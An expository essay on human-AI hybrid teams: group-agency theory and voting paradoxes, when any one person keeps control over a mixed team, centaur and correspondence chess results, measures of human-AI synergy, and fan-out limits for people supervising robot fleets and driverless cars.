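# Human-AI centaur systems: when a mixed team acts beyond any one person's control, and how to measure it

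## Hybrid actors and what it means to control one

A human-AI centaur system is a team of people and AI systems that makes decisions or carries out actions together, in which a person has the job of directing the AI. The name comes from chess, where players began to compete with the help of a computer program. It suggests a human head on a machine's body, with the person directing and the machine supplying the strength. Many mixed teams no longer fit that picture. Software developers hand work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions over several steps. In some hospitals and offices, several people and several AI systems each decide part of one result. The wider term "hybrid actor" covers all of these teams, including centaurs. It refers to people and AI systems whose joint behaviour researchers study as the behaviour of one unit.

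Some researchers study hybrid actors to learn when mixed teams do better than people alone. Others, mostly in AI safety, philosophy and law, ask whether any one person in such a team can still foresee what the team will do, change it, and answer for it afterwards. A team can do something that most of its members oppose even when every member does their job honestly.

### Why the team can be the thing to study

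Suppose a clinic has two doctors and an AI system that reads patient records. The clinic gives a certain drug only if it is safe for the patient and effective against the illness, and both doctors and the AI system judge each question. A patient gets the drug and is then harmed. If the AI system misread the kidney tests, an investigator should look at the model. If a doctor overlooked a correct warning on the screen, the investigator should look at the doctor, and perhaps at the screen. But all three may have performed as they normally do, and the problem may have been the order in which they saw one another's answers or the rule that combined those answers. Neither an audit of the model nor an interview with the doctor will find that kind of problem.

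There is good evidence that such arrangements matter in themselves. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) review decades of experiments and models of group problem solving in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*. Pooling independent judgements makes a group more accurate, but once members can see each other's answers, their opinions become more alike, and the collective error grows even as confidence rises. Densely connected groups do best on easy problems because a good solution spreads fast. Sparser groups do better on hard problems because their members keep trying different approaches for longer. In the clinic, then, it may matter a good deal whether doctor B forms a view before or after seeing the AI system's answer. Most of this evidence comes from groups made up only of people or only of AI systems, and Hemmatian and colleagues treat much of its extension to mixed groups as conjecture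 that still needs experiments. They do point to one failure already known from clinical teams, in which members misjudge which person or machine is responsible for which judgement, and a diagnosis is missed as a result. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) adds a reason to look beyond the pair of one user and one machine, because an AI system in a group also changes how the people in it deal with each other.

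The idea is older than current AI. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins described how a navy ship's crew works out its position: some sailors take bearings, another plots them on a chart, and nobody performs the whole calculation. Hutchins called this distributed cognition. He also found it in airline cockpits, where pilots mark the landing speeds on a dial so that neither has to remember them. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who studied industrial control rooms from the 1980s on, called an operator and machine working together a joint cognitive system, and asked how well it keeps a process under control. The machines in these studies mostly stored, displayed or regulated something, whereas the clinic's AI system answers the same question as the doctors. That makes a different body of theory relevant, on how groups reach judgements.

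### The clinic votes

Doctor A thinks the drug is safe and effective for this patient. Doctor B thinks it is safe but ineffective. The AI system rates it as effective but unsafe.

| | Safe? | Effective? | Treat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor B | Yes | No | No |
| AI system | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the clinic counts the votes in the last column, the patient does not get the drug. If it counts the votes in the first two columns and applies its rule to the results, "safe" and "effective" each pass by two to one, and the patient gets a drug that two of the three members would have withheld.

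Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, shows that it can arise in any group that reasons from shared premises to a conclusion. With two premises, at least one member must agree with the conclusion, but one is enough. In a group of 101, for example, fifty members could reject the first premise and another fifty the second, and both premises would still pass by 51 votes to 50. With three premises, the group can reach a conclusion that no member agrees with. Pettit imagines three worker-owners deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss is bearable. Each of them doubts a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise gets two votes, so a group that follows its majority votes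 on the premises gives up the pay rise against the wishes of every member.

Pettit argues that a group binds itself in this way because it has to stay consistent over time. If a party votes in March against raising taxes and in June for more defence spending, it cannot vote freely in September on the rest of the budget without risking a contradiction, and a party that contradicts itself loses its followers. It could reverse an earlier vote, but not every time, so its past judgements come to determine new ones. A clinic's records can work in the same way. If one meeting records the drug as safe for patients over seventy, and a later one records it as effective for a certain illness, the treatment of the next patient over seventy with that illness follows without anyone having voted on the whole question.

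Better voting rules do not remove the difficulty. In 2002 List and Pettit proved a general impossibility theorem about procedures that meet three requirements: they accept any consistent set of answers from each member, give all members equal weight, and settle every question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question. When the questions are logically connected, as they are in the clinic, no such procedure can guarantee that the group's answers will be complete and consistent and will include everything that follows from them. The clinic that votes on premises gives up the third requirement, because its answer on "treat" does not depend on what the members answered under "treat".

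### Whether the clinic is an agent

List and Pettit take such cases as a reason to speak of group agency, meaning that a group has aims and judgements that explain its behaviour and can differ from its members' own. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent must have representations of how things are, goals for how they should be, and the capacity to pursue those goals in light of those representations. The clinic arguably has all three, in its records, its purpose of curing patients and its orders to the pharmacy. None of the conditions requires consciousness, and Pettit says explicitly that a group can have its own judgements without a collective mind over and above its members.

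The vote counts against an older view, which Pettit attributes to the philosopher Anthony Quinton, that "the clinic believes" is only shorthand for what most people in it believe. The clinic acts on a conclusion that most of its members reject. List adds an argument from scientific practice. If an explanation cannot do without a property, that is a provisional reason to think the property is real, and economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that maximise profit. The argument covers only groups whose behaviour we cannot explain without treating them as agents. List accepts that this leaves out many groups, such as strikers or villagers who build a well together, who act jointly without forming a new agent. The same may be true of two doctors and an AI system that happen to share one case.

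Critics argue that the outcome can be explained without referring to the group. Members who anticipate the procedure can vote strategically. Doctor B, who opposes treatment, can also answer "no" on safety, which leaves doctor A as the only vote for "safe", and the patient goes untreated. An observer who looks only at the clinic as a whole would conclude that its view of the drug's safety had changed, when doctor B had actually learned how the votes are counted. This is a strong objection to treating groups as units that can be understood without looking at their members. It is weaker against the original case, in which everyone answers honestly and the result still surprises them.

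*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a formal test of whether a group acts as a single agent. The test is to model the group as one agent with one goal, change something about the members, and check whether the model still predicts what the group does. The model must also predict that behaviour varies with circumstances, because anything "maximises" a goal that never changes. The paper applies the test to five simulated countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each vote on how much to pollute. It alters the citizens' preferences and compares the model's predictions with a baseline that assumes no change. When each country used median voting, the model's error was 0.142, against 1.248 for the baseline, an improvement of 88.6 per cent. The improvement was 95.0 per cent under a scheme that charges voters for the effect of their votes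 on others. When a citizen drawn by lot decided for the whole country, the model did 9.3 per cent worse than the baseline. The simulation is highly simplified, and its countries had goals of the same mathematical form as their citizens' goals, which probably helped the fit. Even so, it shows group agency as a matter of degree that depends heavily on the rule for combining votes.

The same paper gives an example of a system with an aim that neither of its parts has. In a common machine-learning design, a "critic" scores actions and an "actor" picks the one with the highest score. The critic adjusts its scores only to predict a reward correctly. Neither part maximises the reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that there is a faithful higher-level model in which the pair does.

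Some AI safety researchers want a general theory of this layering, which they call hierarchical agency, where agents are made up of agents that may themselves contain agents. They compare the subject to strategy before game theory, when generals and gamblers had scattered insights but no common mathematics. The theory would describe a company and its employees with the same kind of mathematical object, and would allow the company to have goals about its employees, such as their loyalty. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that agreement does not automatically pass down the layers. For example, a worker may share a group's aims while the worker's desire for sleep conflicts with them. The paper also proves that one can split any agent into any number of distinct subagents whose beliefs, combined by a weighted multiplication of probabilities,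 give those of the original. Sceptics can therefore object that, since every agent can be divided in endlessly many ways, saying that an agent consists of agents tells us little until somebody shows that one particular division predicts something. Some people who accept that it matters when several agents count as one still doubt that the hierarchy adds much. They seem to be right about the clinic, where we already know the parts and need to find out who sees which answers, and when.

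### The view that AI is a tool

A simpler view is that AI is a tool and only people act, so the clinic's treatment is the work of doctors using software. This view is attractive because a person who uses an ordinary tool starts the action, sets its limits and answers for the result, which makes it clear who has authority. List, who is sympathetic to the idea of artificial agents, grants that the less autonomous systems may be best seen as advanced tools.

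*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) rejects the position for AI agents that act unprompted, because in the workplace studied, such agents shared the initiative and some of the evaluation with human staff. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) warns against treating agents as either neutral tools or human colleagues. An agent reviews work because its prompt and permissions make it do so. It has no professional loyalty and bears no moral responsibility. Lawyers remain accountable for the advice and engineers for the software, whatever work the agents did beforehand.

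The tool view gives a strong account of who should answer for the result, but it settles much less about control. Pettit's examples involve only judges and workers, with no machines. If the clinic replaced its AI system with a printed risk score, which anyone would call a tool, and the rules counted that score as a third vote, the arithmetic would be exactly the same.

Another objection is that an AI system may be unable to share an intention with people. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's analysis, which Pettit sets out, you and I share an intention when each of us intends that we do the thing, each intends it because the other does too, and both of us know all this. An AI system may have no intentions about "us", in which case the doctors act together and the software is at most their instrument. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that function can stand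 in for shared experience. On its account, people and machines form a collective agent if their goals line up, their abilities complement each other and their interaction is stable, as when a radiologist learns how an AI system tends to err while feedback from the radiologist refines the system. This account is open to the complaint of "cognitive bloat", that a scholar who looks things up all day would have to count a search engine's servers as part of her mind. The paper responds by including only components that the whole cannot process its information without.

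The reply may work, but it excludes the mixed teams one most wants to understand, those that nobody can steer any longer. The paper builds human control into its definition, since the people in such a collective agent can adjust the AI system and so keep control of its goals. Pettit thinks a group's unity does not come from shared intentions. People can share every intention Bratman requires, including the intention to follow the majority, and still adopt contradictory positions by voting.

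### Three conditions for individual control

One can ask who controls the clinic without first deciding whether it is an agent, because neither answer determines the other. A clinic whose owner decides everything is easy to predict as a single agent, yet one person controls it completely. In financial markets, trading algorithms that react alike can produce swings that no one controls, though few people would say the market was aiming for them.

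A person has individual control over what a hybrid actor does if that person has the knowledge, power and time to change it. Knowledge means knowing what the team is about to do and what would alter it. Power means having an available action that would alter it, and time means being able to complete that action before the result can no longer be changed. This working definition is meant for comparing very different teams. It stays close to the usual conditions for holding a person responsible, which Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues list in *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*: the person caused the outcome, knew what it would involve and could reasonably have acted otherwise. When no individual meets these conditions, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap. Control is narrower than responsibility, and one can check for it before anything has gone wrong.

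Doctor B's case shows how the conditions depend on each other. Voting against treatment has no effect, because the clinic does not count that column. Changing the answer on "effective" to "yes" only adds to the majority for it. Doctor B can stop the drug only by answering "no" on safety, which doctor B does not believe, and only if doctor B knows both the rule and the AI system's output. An honest doctor who has not seen the tally therefore has no control here, despite holding a third of the votes.

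Control also depends on time. Suppose doctor B needs 15 minutes to notice the odd result, 8 to decide what to do and 2 to change the entry. If the pharmacy releases the drug after 10 minutes, doctor B's correction comes 15 minutes too late. A half-hour hold on new orders would restore control without changing the people or the AI system. Some systems can't use a hold. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that a driverless car must make split-second decisions to avoid an accident, with no time to consult a human controller.

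People can also have the wrong kind of knowledge to control a hybrid team. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* defends hybrid agents with an imagined diagnostic team that is right in 99.5 per cent of cases, misses an illness in 0.4 per cent and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent. It concludes that such a team is predictable in the aggregate even if single cases are not. That is correct, since over 10,000 patients the team's doctors should expect 40 missed illnesses and 10 false alarms. But they still do not know which patients these are, and they need to know that to step in.

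Loss of control is therefore a matter of degree, and in principle one can count it. Suppose that over 100 decisions doctor B knew enough in 80, had the power in 90 and had the time in 60. All three conditions held together in at most 60 decisions, and may have done so in as few as 30 if the failures fell on different ones. Finding the actual number requires a record of all three conditions for each decision. The same person must also meet all three. If only doctor A understands the case, only an administrator can cancel the order and only doctor B is at a desk in time, then nobody has individual control, even though the clinic as a whole has the knowledge, power and time it needs.

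All of this can happen without a hostile machine. In the example, the AI system's output was against treatment. The two doctors can still have control together even though neither has it alone. They hold two of the three votes, so they decide any question on which they agree, provided they talk in time. If two more AI systems joined the panel, the doctors would hold only two of five votes, and three matching AI outputs would decide every question, whatever the doctors thought.

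## Centaur chess and the shrinking human share

Chess is a good place to study how much the person in a mixed team contributes, because such teams have competed since the 1990s under fixed rules, with every move recorded. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov then proposed that people and machines play as partners, a format he called advanced chess. He hoped it would produce the highest level of chess ever played, as he recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). He and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played the first match in León, Spain, in June 1998, each with an hour per game and a computer running Fritz 5. The players formed plans, entered candidate moves and used the computer's analysis to check for blunders, but they made the final decision on every move. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier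 Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, which suggests that the machines made up for much of the difference between the two men, though ten games are a small sample.

Freestyle chess, which began with a small online tournament in August 2004, dropped nearly all the restrictions. An entrant could be a grandmaster with a laptop, a group of friends with several computers, or a chess program (an "engine") running alone.

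### The amateurs who won in 2005

A team called ZackS won the first big freestyle tournament, in June 2005. Many spectators assumed ZackS was a grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire rated 1685 and 1398, who had used three ordinary computers. Some of their grandmaster opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher, and in normal chess even a 400-point lead predicts a score of about 91 per cent. In the final, Cramton and Stephen beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong human partner and his own computers, by 2.5 to 1.5.

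Computing power alone did not win either. Two versions of Hydra, a machine built specially for chess, entered with 16 and 32 processors, and both were out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). One engine playing without human help got further, but a grandmaster with a lesser machine then outclassed it, as ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* put it.

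The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked up to three candidate moves, from experience or because the engines agreed on them, and each player analysed different ones. When either found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, knowing well which positions each engine tended to misjudge. Stephen had tested one of their openings in hundreds of online engine games. In the third game of the final they also watched Dobrov's clock. After he played his first few moves instantly, he began taking two or three minutes over each, and they concluded that his preparation had run out. At move 23 almost every engine recommended a pawn move. They moved the queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen to carry out his only sensible plan, and they won.

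Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. Researchers now call this Kasparov's law, though it is drawn largely from one tournament. The final was decided by a single win, with the other three games drawn, and nobody entered the same three computers without Cramton and Stephen for comparison. The word "weak" is also misleading, because the two were weak at chess but expert at working with engines, and that expertise evidently counted for a lot in 2005.

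The human contribution soon counted for less. A team running Hydra won the second tournament after a last-round fight with a German centaur team, which ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* describes. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported that in June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing on its own finished first of 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament. Vasik Rajlich, the programmer of a leading engine, won the final, however. Ten years later an engine won a freestyle event outright and the best centaur came third.

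### A world championship without a won game

Correspondence chess, in which a game can last more than a year, shows most clearly what happened next. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, so its world championship is now a contest between centaurs. The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) has counted the draws in each final up to the 32nd, and the ICCF has published the result of the 33rd.

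| Final | Years | Draws | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 22 of 85 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 52 of 120 | 43.3% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 71 of 105 | 67.6% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 127 of 136 | 93.4% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 126 of 136 | 92.6% |

Even the last figure understates the change. According to ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025), all ten wins in the 33rd final came about because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the event. Ten players drew all their other games and share the title. The 32nd final had 17 decisive games, but one player lost 13 of them. Without that player's games, the tally in *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a Chess.com post, is 116 draws and 4 wins.

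The American Jon Edwards, who won that final, writes in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) that the best players still choose their own moves, because engines do not give a clear answer in every position. His best example is a 2017 game against the Russian champion Evgeny Lobanov, in which he played a bishop move that people and engines had both missed because it seems to lose a piece. Edwards thought of the move himself and used the computer to confirm it.

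But Edwards also says that such chances have largely gone. His *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) dates the Lobanov game to the time before engines used neural networks, and attributes one of his two wins in the world final to a clerical error. He thinks the main remaining hope is very slow manoeuvring, where the benefit lies too far ahead for an engine to calculate. He tried this in the final against Sergey Osipov, and it took him 37 moves to induce Osipov to advance one pawn by one square. He believed he could force the next advance too, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50. The game ended in a draw at move 119.

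These results have two possible explanations. The person may add almost nothing to a modern engine, or may still add something that no longer shows in the results. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play well enough, and if a team already draws every game as Black, defending better can't improve its results. The draws show that differences in skill between the best correspondence players hardly affect results any more. Because no engine competes in these finals by itself, we can't tell from the draws what the players add to their engines.

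### Measuring what the person adds

To find that out, one needs three scores on the same task: the person's alone, the machine's alone and the team's. Synergy is the team's score minus the score of its best member. If *T* is the team's score, *H* the person's and *A* the machine's, then

synergy = *T* − max(*H*, *A*).

Many studies and most product advertisements use a weaker measure, *T* − *H*, the team's improvement over the unaided person. The two measures can have opposite signs.

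Suppose 100 chess positions each have one best move. A club player working alone finds it in 50, and an engine finds it in 90. The player then goes through the positions again with the engine's suggestions on the screen and overrules 15 of them. Of these changes, 3 replace a wrong move with the right one, 9 replace the right move with a wrong one, and 3 replace one wrong move with another. The team's score is 90 + 3 − 9 = 84. That is 34 more than the player scored alone, but synergy relative to the engine alone is 84 − 90 = −6, so the player would have done better to accept every suggestion.

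When the engine is the stronger member, synergy depends on whether the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. This gets harder as the engine improves. If the engine is right in 99 of 100 positions, the person has only one mistake to correct. If they correct it but wrongly overrule the engine in two other positions, the team makes two mistakes where the engine alone would have made one.

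A player who always defers to the machine gets a synergy of exactly zero, so in principle adding a person never has to hurt the team. To do better than zero, the player has to recognise the rare cases where the machine is wrong. A player who is much weaker than the machine will often be unable to tell these from cases where the machine is right for reasons the player doesn't understand.

### What experiments outside chess have found

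Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone examined how common this is in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. They pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Across 370 comparisons, the combination did on average 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 worse). So the typical team in these studies, like the club player, would have done better to defer to its stronger member.

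Results varied a good deal around the average. Teams showed losses on decision tasks, such as classifying an image or forecasting demand. They showed average gains on creative tasks, such as writing a text, but only about a tenth of the comparisons involved such tasks, too few to rule out a true effect of zero. Adding the AI system helped when people were better alone, but adding people did harm when the system was better alone. The AI systems in these experiments are at least three years old, so the results are now a historical baseline.

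Tong's more recent review of sixty years of ideas about human-AI teams, *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), finds the same pattern of losses in judgement tasks and gains in creating content and formulating problems. Tong attributes the failures partly to people who follow bad advice or reject good advice, and partly to skills that fade as people use them less. As a remedy, Tong proposes that people and AI systems learn each other's strengths, and that the AI system explain its own weak points. This fits the case of Cramton and Stephen, who had worked out for themselves where their engines went wrong, but a well-prepared amateur could still correct those engines.

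Kasparov's claim was about process, and a small experiment at the University of Milano-Bicocca varied that process. Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles and advice from an apparent chatbot whose answers the researchers had scripted, 13 right and 6 wrong. The first nine were right, to build trust. Everyone first answered alone. Then 22 students worked as centaurs, one person with the AI advice, and the rest worked in groups of four. Some groups saw the advice before discussing the puzzle, and others agreed on an answer before seeing it.

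The centaurs ended at 69.14 per cent, almost the same as the advice they had been given. The groups that saw the advice first reached 78.95 per cent and those that talked first reached 75 per cent, a synergy of about 10.5 and 6.6 percentage points respectively. Kasparov would have predicted this, but neither synergy figure is statistically significant (p = 0.109 and p = 0.300). Natali and colleagues therefore call for a larger study.

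They also conclude that discussion among peers is the most powerful aid to human performance, but in the groups that talked first, the stage with AI advice removed more errors than discussion alone. Combining the members' separate answers by a weighted vote gave 38 errors. Discussion cut this by 6, to 32, and the AI advice, with another minute to talk it over, cut it by 13, to 19. The effect of the order of the steps is also hard to judge, because the groups that saw the advice first had two minutes to discuss it and the others had only one.

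Groups in the experiment were less likely to drop a correct answer because the AI advice was wrong, which is a plausible reason why they might keep an advantage for longer than single centaurs. Four people who have each answered privately can check the advice partly independently, and Hemmatian and colleagues found that independence makes groups accurate. But the scripted advice was wrong almost a third of the time, and Natali and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reflect what current language models can do. If the advice were right 99 times in 100, even a group with excellent habits could add little.

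### Human, cyborg and AI periods

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit has proposed that each field of work can pass through three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI systems. In the cyborg period, mixed teams outperform both people and AI systems working alone. In the AI period, AI systems outperform people, and adding a person no longer makes a noticeable difference. Synergy, as used above, is clearly positive in the cyborg period and falls to about zero or below in the AI period. Fields reach these points at different times, and the order may matter. For example, the world may look very different if AI research is automated before coordination between governments and companies, rather than after.

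Chess fits the scheme fairly well. People were stronger until the 1990s, centaurs won in 2005, and by 2017 an engine could finish ahead of them. Kasparov later described the years of real competition between people and machines as "a tiny dot on the historical timeline", as Collins quotes in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*. The date of the last transition is less certain than people often suggest. Engine ratings usually come from tournaments on equal hardware, while centaurs use whatever they can afford, so the two aren't directly comparable. A better test is to fix a budget, say $1,000, and find the split between a person's time and computing that produces the best game. If the best split is to spend everything on computing, the person's share has fallen to zero, even if a person who works for free would do no harm.

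Chess is a much less certain guide to other fields. The 2024 meta-analysis gives some support for extending the pattern, since people improved results where they were the stronger member and worsened them where they were the weaker one, as one would expect if fields were at different points on the same path. The gains in creative tasks could mean that those fields are still in the cyborg period, or that they work differently. In chess the goal is fixed, and the person and the engine see the same board. But a doctor may know something about the patient that is not in the record, and a client who commissions a design partly decides what counts as a good one. People in such positions can keep contributing after the machine has become better at every task they both do. The scheme allows for this, since under it some fields may never enter an AI period and others may skip the cyborg period. That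 makes it a useful vocabulary, but it can't be used to predict how long people in a hospital or a software company will go on improving the results.

### Playing strength and control

Even a perfect measurement of synergy would not show who controls the team. If a correspondence player submits the engine's first choice at every move, synergy is zero, and the games would be the same if the player's account ran automatically. But the player sees each move before it is sent, has an average of five days per move at the pace of the 32nd final, and can play any legal move instead. The player therefore meets two of the three conditions for individual control, power and time, and lacks at most the third, knowing when to use them. Conversely, a friend who prepared the team's openings months earlier may have added more to its score than anyone else, but cannot change a move once the game starts.

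A synergy of zero also does not distinguish a player who studies every engine suggestion and agrees with it from one who has stopped checking them, because their games would be identical. Someone would have to slip a bad move in among the suggestions and see which player sends it.

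## One person supervising many robots or driverless cars

A person who supervises a fleet of robots has to divide each hour among dozens of machines, whereas a correspondence chess player directs one engine and has days to think about each move. Most of what a robot does happens while its supervisor is attending to another one. Roboticists have studied this limit since the early 2000s. They use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can supervise before some go unattended.

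### Dividing one person's time

The basic formula comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Their example is a simple robot that travels in whatever direction the user chooses until it meets a tree or a rock, where it stops. Its neglect time, NT, is how long it can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Its interaction time, IT, is how long the person needs to see what has gone wrong and give a new instruction. Each robot takes up a share IT/(NT + IT) of the person's time, and the person has no time left when the shares add up to one. That happens at

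fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1.

If a machine runs unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, it takes up 2 minutes in every 22, or one eleventh of the person's time. One person can therefore handle 11 such machines. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the same idea to work out how a robot's autonomy and the design of its controls together determine how much time a person has left for other robots.

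Researchers can also measure fan-out directly, either by adding robots until the results stop improving or by giving someone more robots than anyone could use and counting at intervals how many are working acceptably. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, rearranged the formula to calculate interaction effort from the fan-out and the time the robots stayed active. They couldn't measure the effort by observation because an observer can't tell whether a silent supervisor is thinking about a robot or daydreaming.

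A higher fan-out is not always an improvement. If the robot in the example moves at half speed, it takes twice as long to meet an obstacle, so its NT rises to 40 minutes and the formula gives 21 machines instead of 11. But the 21 slow machines cover no more ground than the 11 fast ones.

The formula also depends on three assumptions that often fail in real fleets. The machines have to be independent, so that helping one doesn't hinder another and their requests don't come in bunches. The person has to know at once which machine needs attention. Switching between machines has to take no time. If the supervisor needs an extra minute each time to recall what a robot was doing, IT rises from 2 to 3 minutes and fan-out falls from 11 to 7. Olsen and Goodrich expected interaction effort to grow with the number of robots, because the person has to remember the state of each one.

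Even neglect time depends partly on the person. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can run alone from how long the supervisor thinks it can, and they find that the two most common models of fan-out both overestimate it. If a robot can run for 20 minutes and each visit takes 2, a supervisor who trusts it for only 10 minutes can manage 6 machines. A supervisor who trusts it for 30 minutes can nominally manage 16, but each machine stands idle for 10 minutes in every 32. On average 10 of the 16 are working, the same number as if the supervisor had judged the time correctly and managed 11.

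### Waiting for attention

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting for help, WT:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

If each request in the example waits 3 minutes, the result is 20/(2 + 3) + 1, and fan-out drops from 11 to 5.

A supervisor of 5 machines would be busy for only 10 minutes in every 25, because waiting uses up the machine's time, not the supervisor's. Cummings and Mitchell mean the formula as a cautious upper limit, not a forecast. Waiting time also depends on how many machines share the supervisor. If the running and repair times vary at random around the same averages, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of 4.3 minutes with 11 machines and less than a minute with 5. Running 11 machines would also keep the supervisor busy without a break, and Cummings and Mitchell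 cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. That threshold alone would limit the supervisor in the example to 7 machines.

In their own experiment, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on missions against air defences. Time spent queuing behind other drones averaged 35 seconds, while time in which a drone needed help and the operator had not noticed averaged 264 seconds. These unnoticed waits made up 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones.

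More automation helped less than one might expect. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, which should have removed most of the queue. Predicted capacity was still 36 per cent lower than under the formula that leaves out waiting, and with other designs it was up to 67 per cent lower. Only three people used each design, so these percentages are rough. The operators struggled most with a display that marked future busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. They became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones and could not effectively control even the four they had. The basic formula assumes that operators know when there is a problem. These operators usually had the power to fix a problem, and often had the time, but did not know there was one.

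### A hundred robots and one commander

In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one operator controlled at most 12 aircraft. Later field trials by DARPA, the US military's research agency, reached far larger numbers. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. It studies the final exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, held in November 2021 in a mock town on the Fort Campbell army base. A "swarm commander" in a virtual-reality headset sent small drones and ground vehicles to search for markers that stood for enemies, bombs and intelligence. In one two-hour shift the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes another team's system, asks whether one operator can command more than 150.

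The commander reached these numbers by giving few orders to individual vehicles. The team wrote a mission plan before each shift, and the commander launched it in stages and added group orders, called tactics, such as "surveil this building". A program called the dispatcher usually chose nearby vehicles with the right equipment. Each vehicle then planned its own route, and drones flew home on their own when finished. At the start of the shift with 103 vehicles, the commander sent out the first wave using a plan with eight tactics, so in terms of the fan-out formula, the commander was supervising closer to eight tasks than a hundred robots.

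Other people did much of the work. They watched for danger in the field, changed batteries, revived disabled drones and told the commander which tactics to issue. The vehicles were also not all active at once, because simulated enemies disabled many soon after launch and a drone's battery lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. The number deployed is therefore higher than the fan-out Olsen and Goodrich would have got by counting only the active robots.

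Adams and colleagues measured the commander's workload by recording heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and the noise in the room. Neural networks used these signals to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more meant overload. About 3 per cent of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) reached that level. The share was 16.2 per cent (70 of 432) during the first 35 minutes of a demonstration for important visitors. The longest unbroken overload, over four minutes, came a day later, when the team was struggling with a failing radio network and had almost nothing in the air, so the number of robots was not always what made the work hard.

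These figures are approximate. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from an average in a model of a different task, although one commander considered vision the largest part of the job. The noise meter failed in every shift, and stress probably pushed the estimates of physical effort too high. Both commanders had helped to develop the system over four years, so a newly trained soldier might find the job considerably harder. Most importantly, the study measured how hard the commanders worked, not how many of the robots' wrong moves they noticed in time to correct.

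After the exercise, one commander described feeling "red lined" when they could no longer trust the dispatcher. The exercise mixed real and simulated drones, and the dispatcher would assign either kind to a task. The commander had to select only simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew. The dispatcher's advantage disappeared once it mattered which individual robot moved, because the commander had to go back to choosing robots one by one.

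In the last shift, two commanders shared the swarm, each responsible for half of the team's area. The log of tactics did not record who issued each order, so the researchers could not tell the two commanders' decisions apart. If a drone had injured someone, an investigator using that log would have had the same difficulty.

### What Waymo's assistants can do

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its fleet is far larger than the OFFSET team's, but more people share the work, and each supervises much less closely. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its remote assistants answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. A car sends a request when its driving software needs information, and the software can use or reject the answer. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one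 for every 43.

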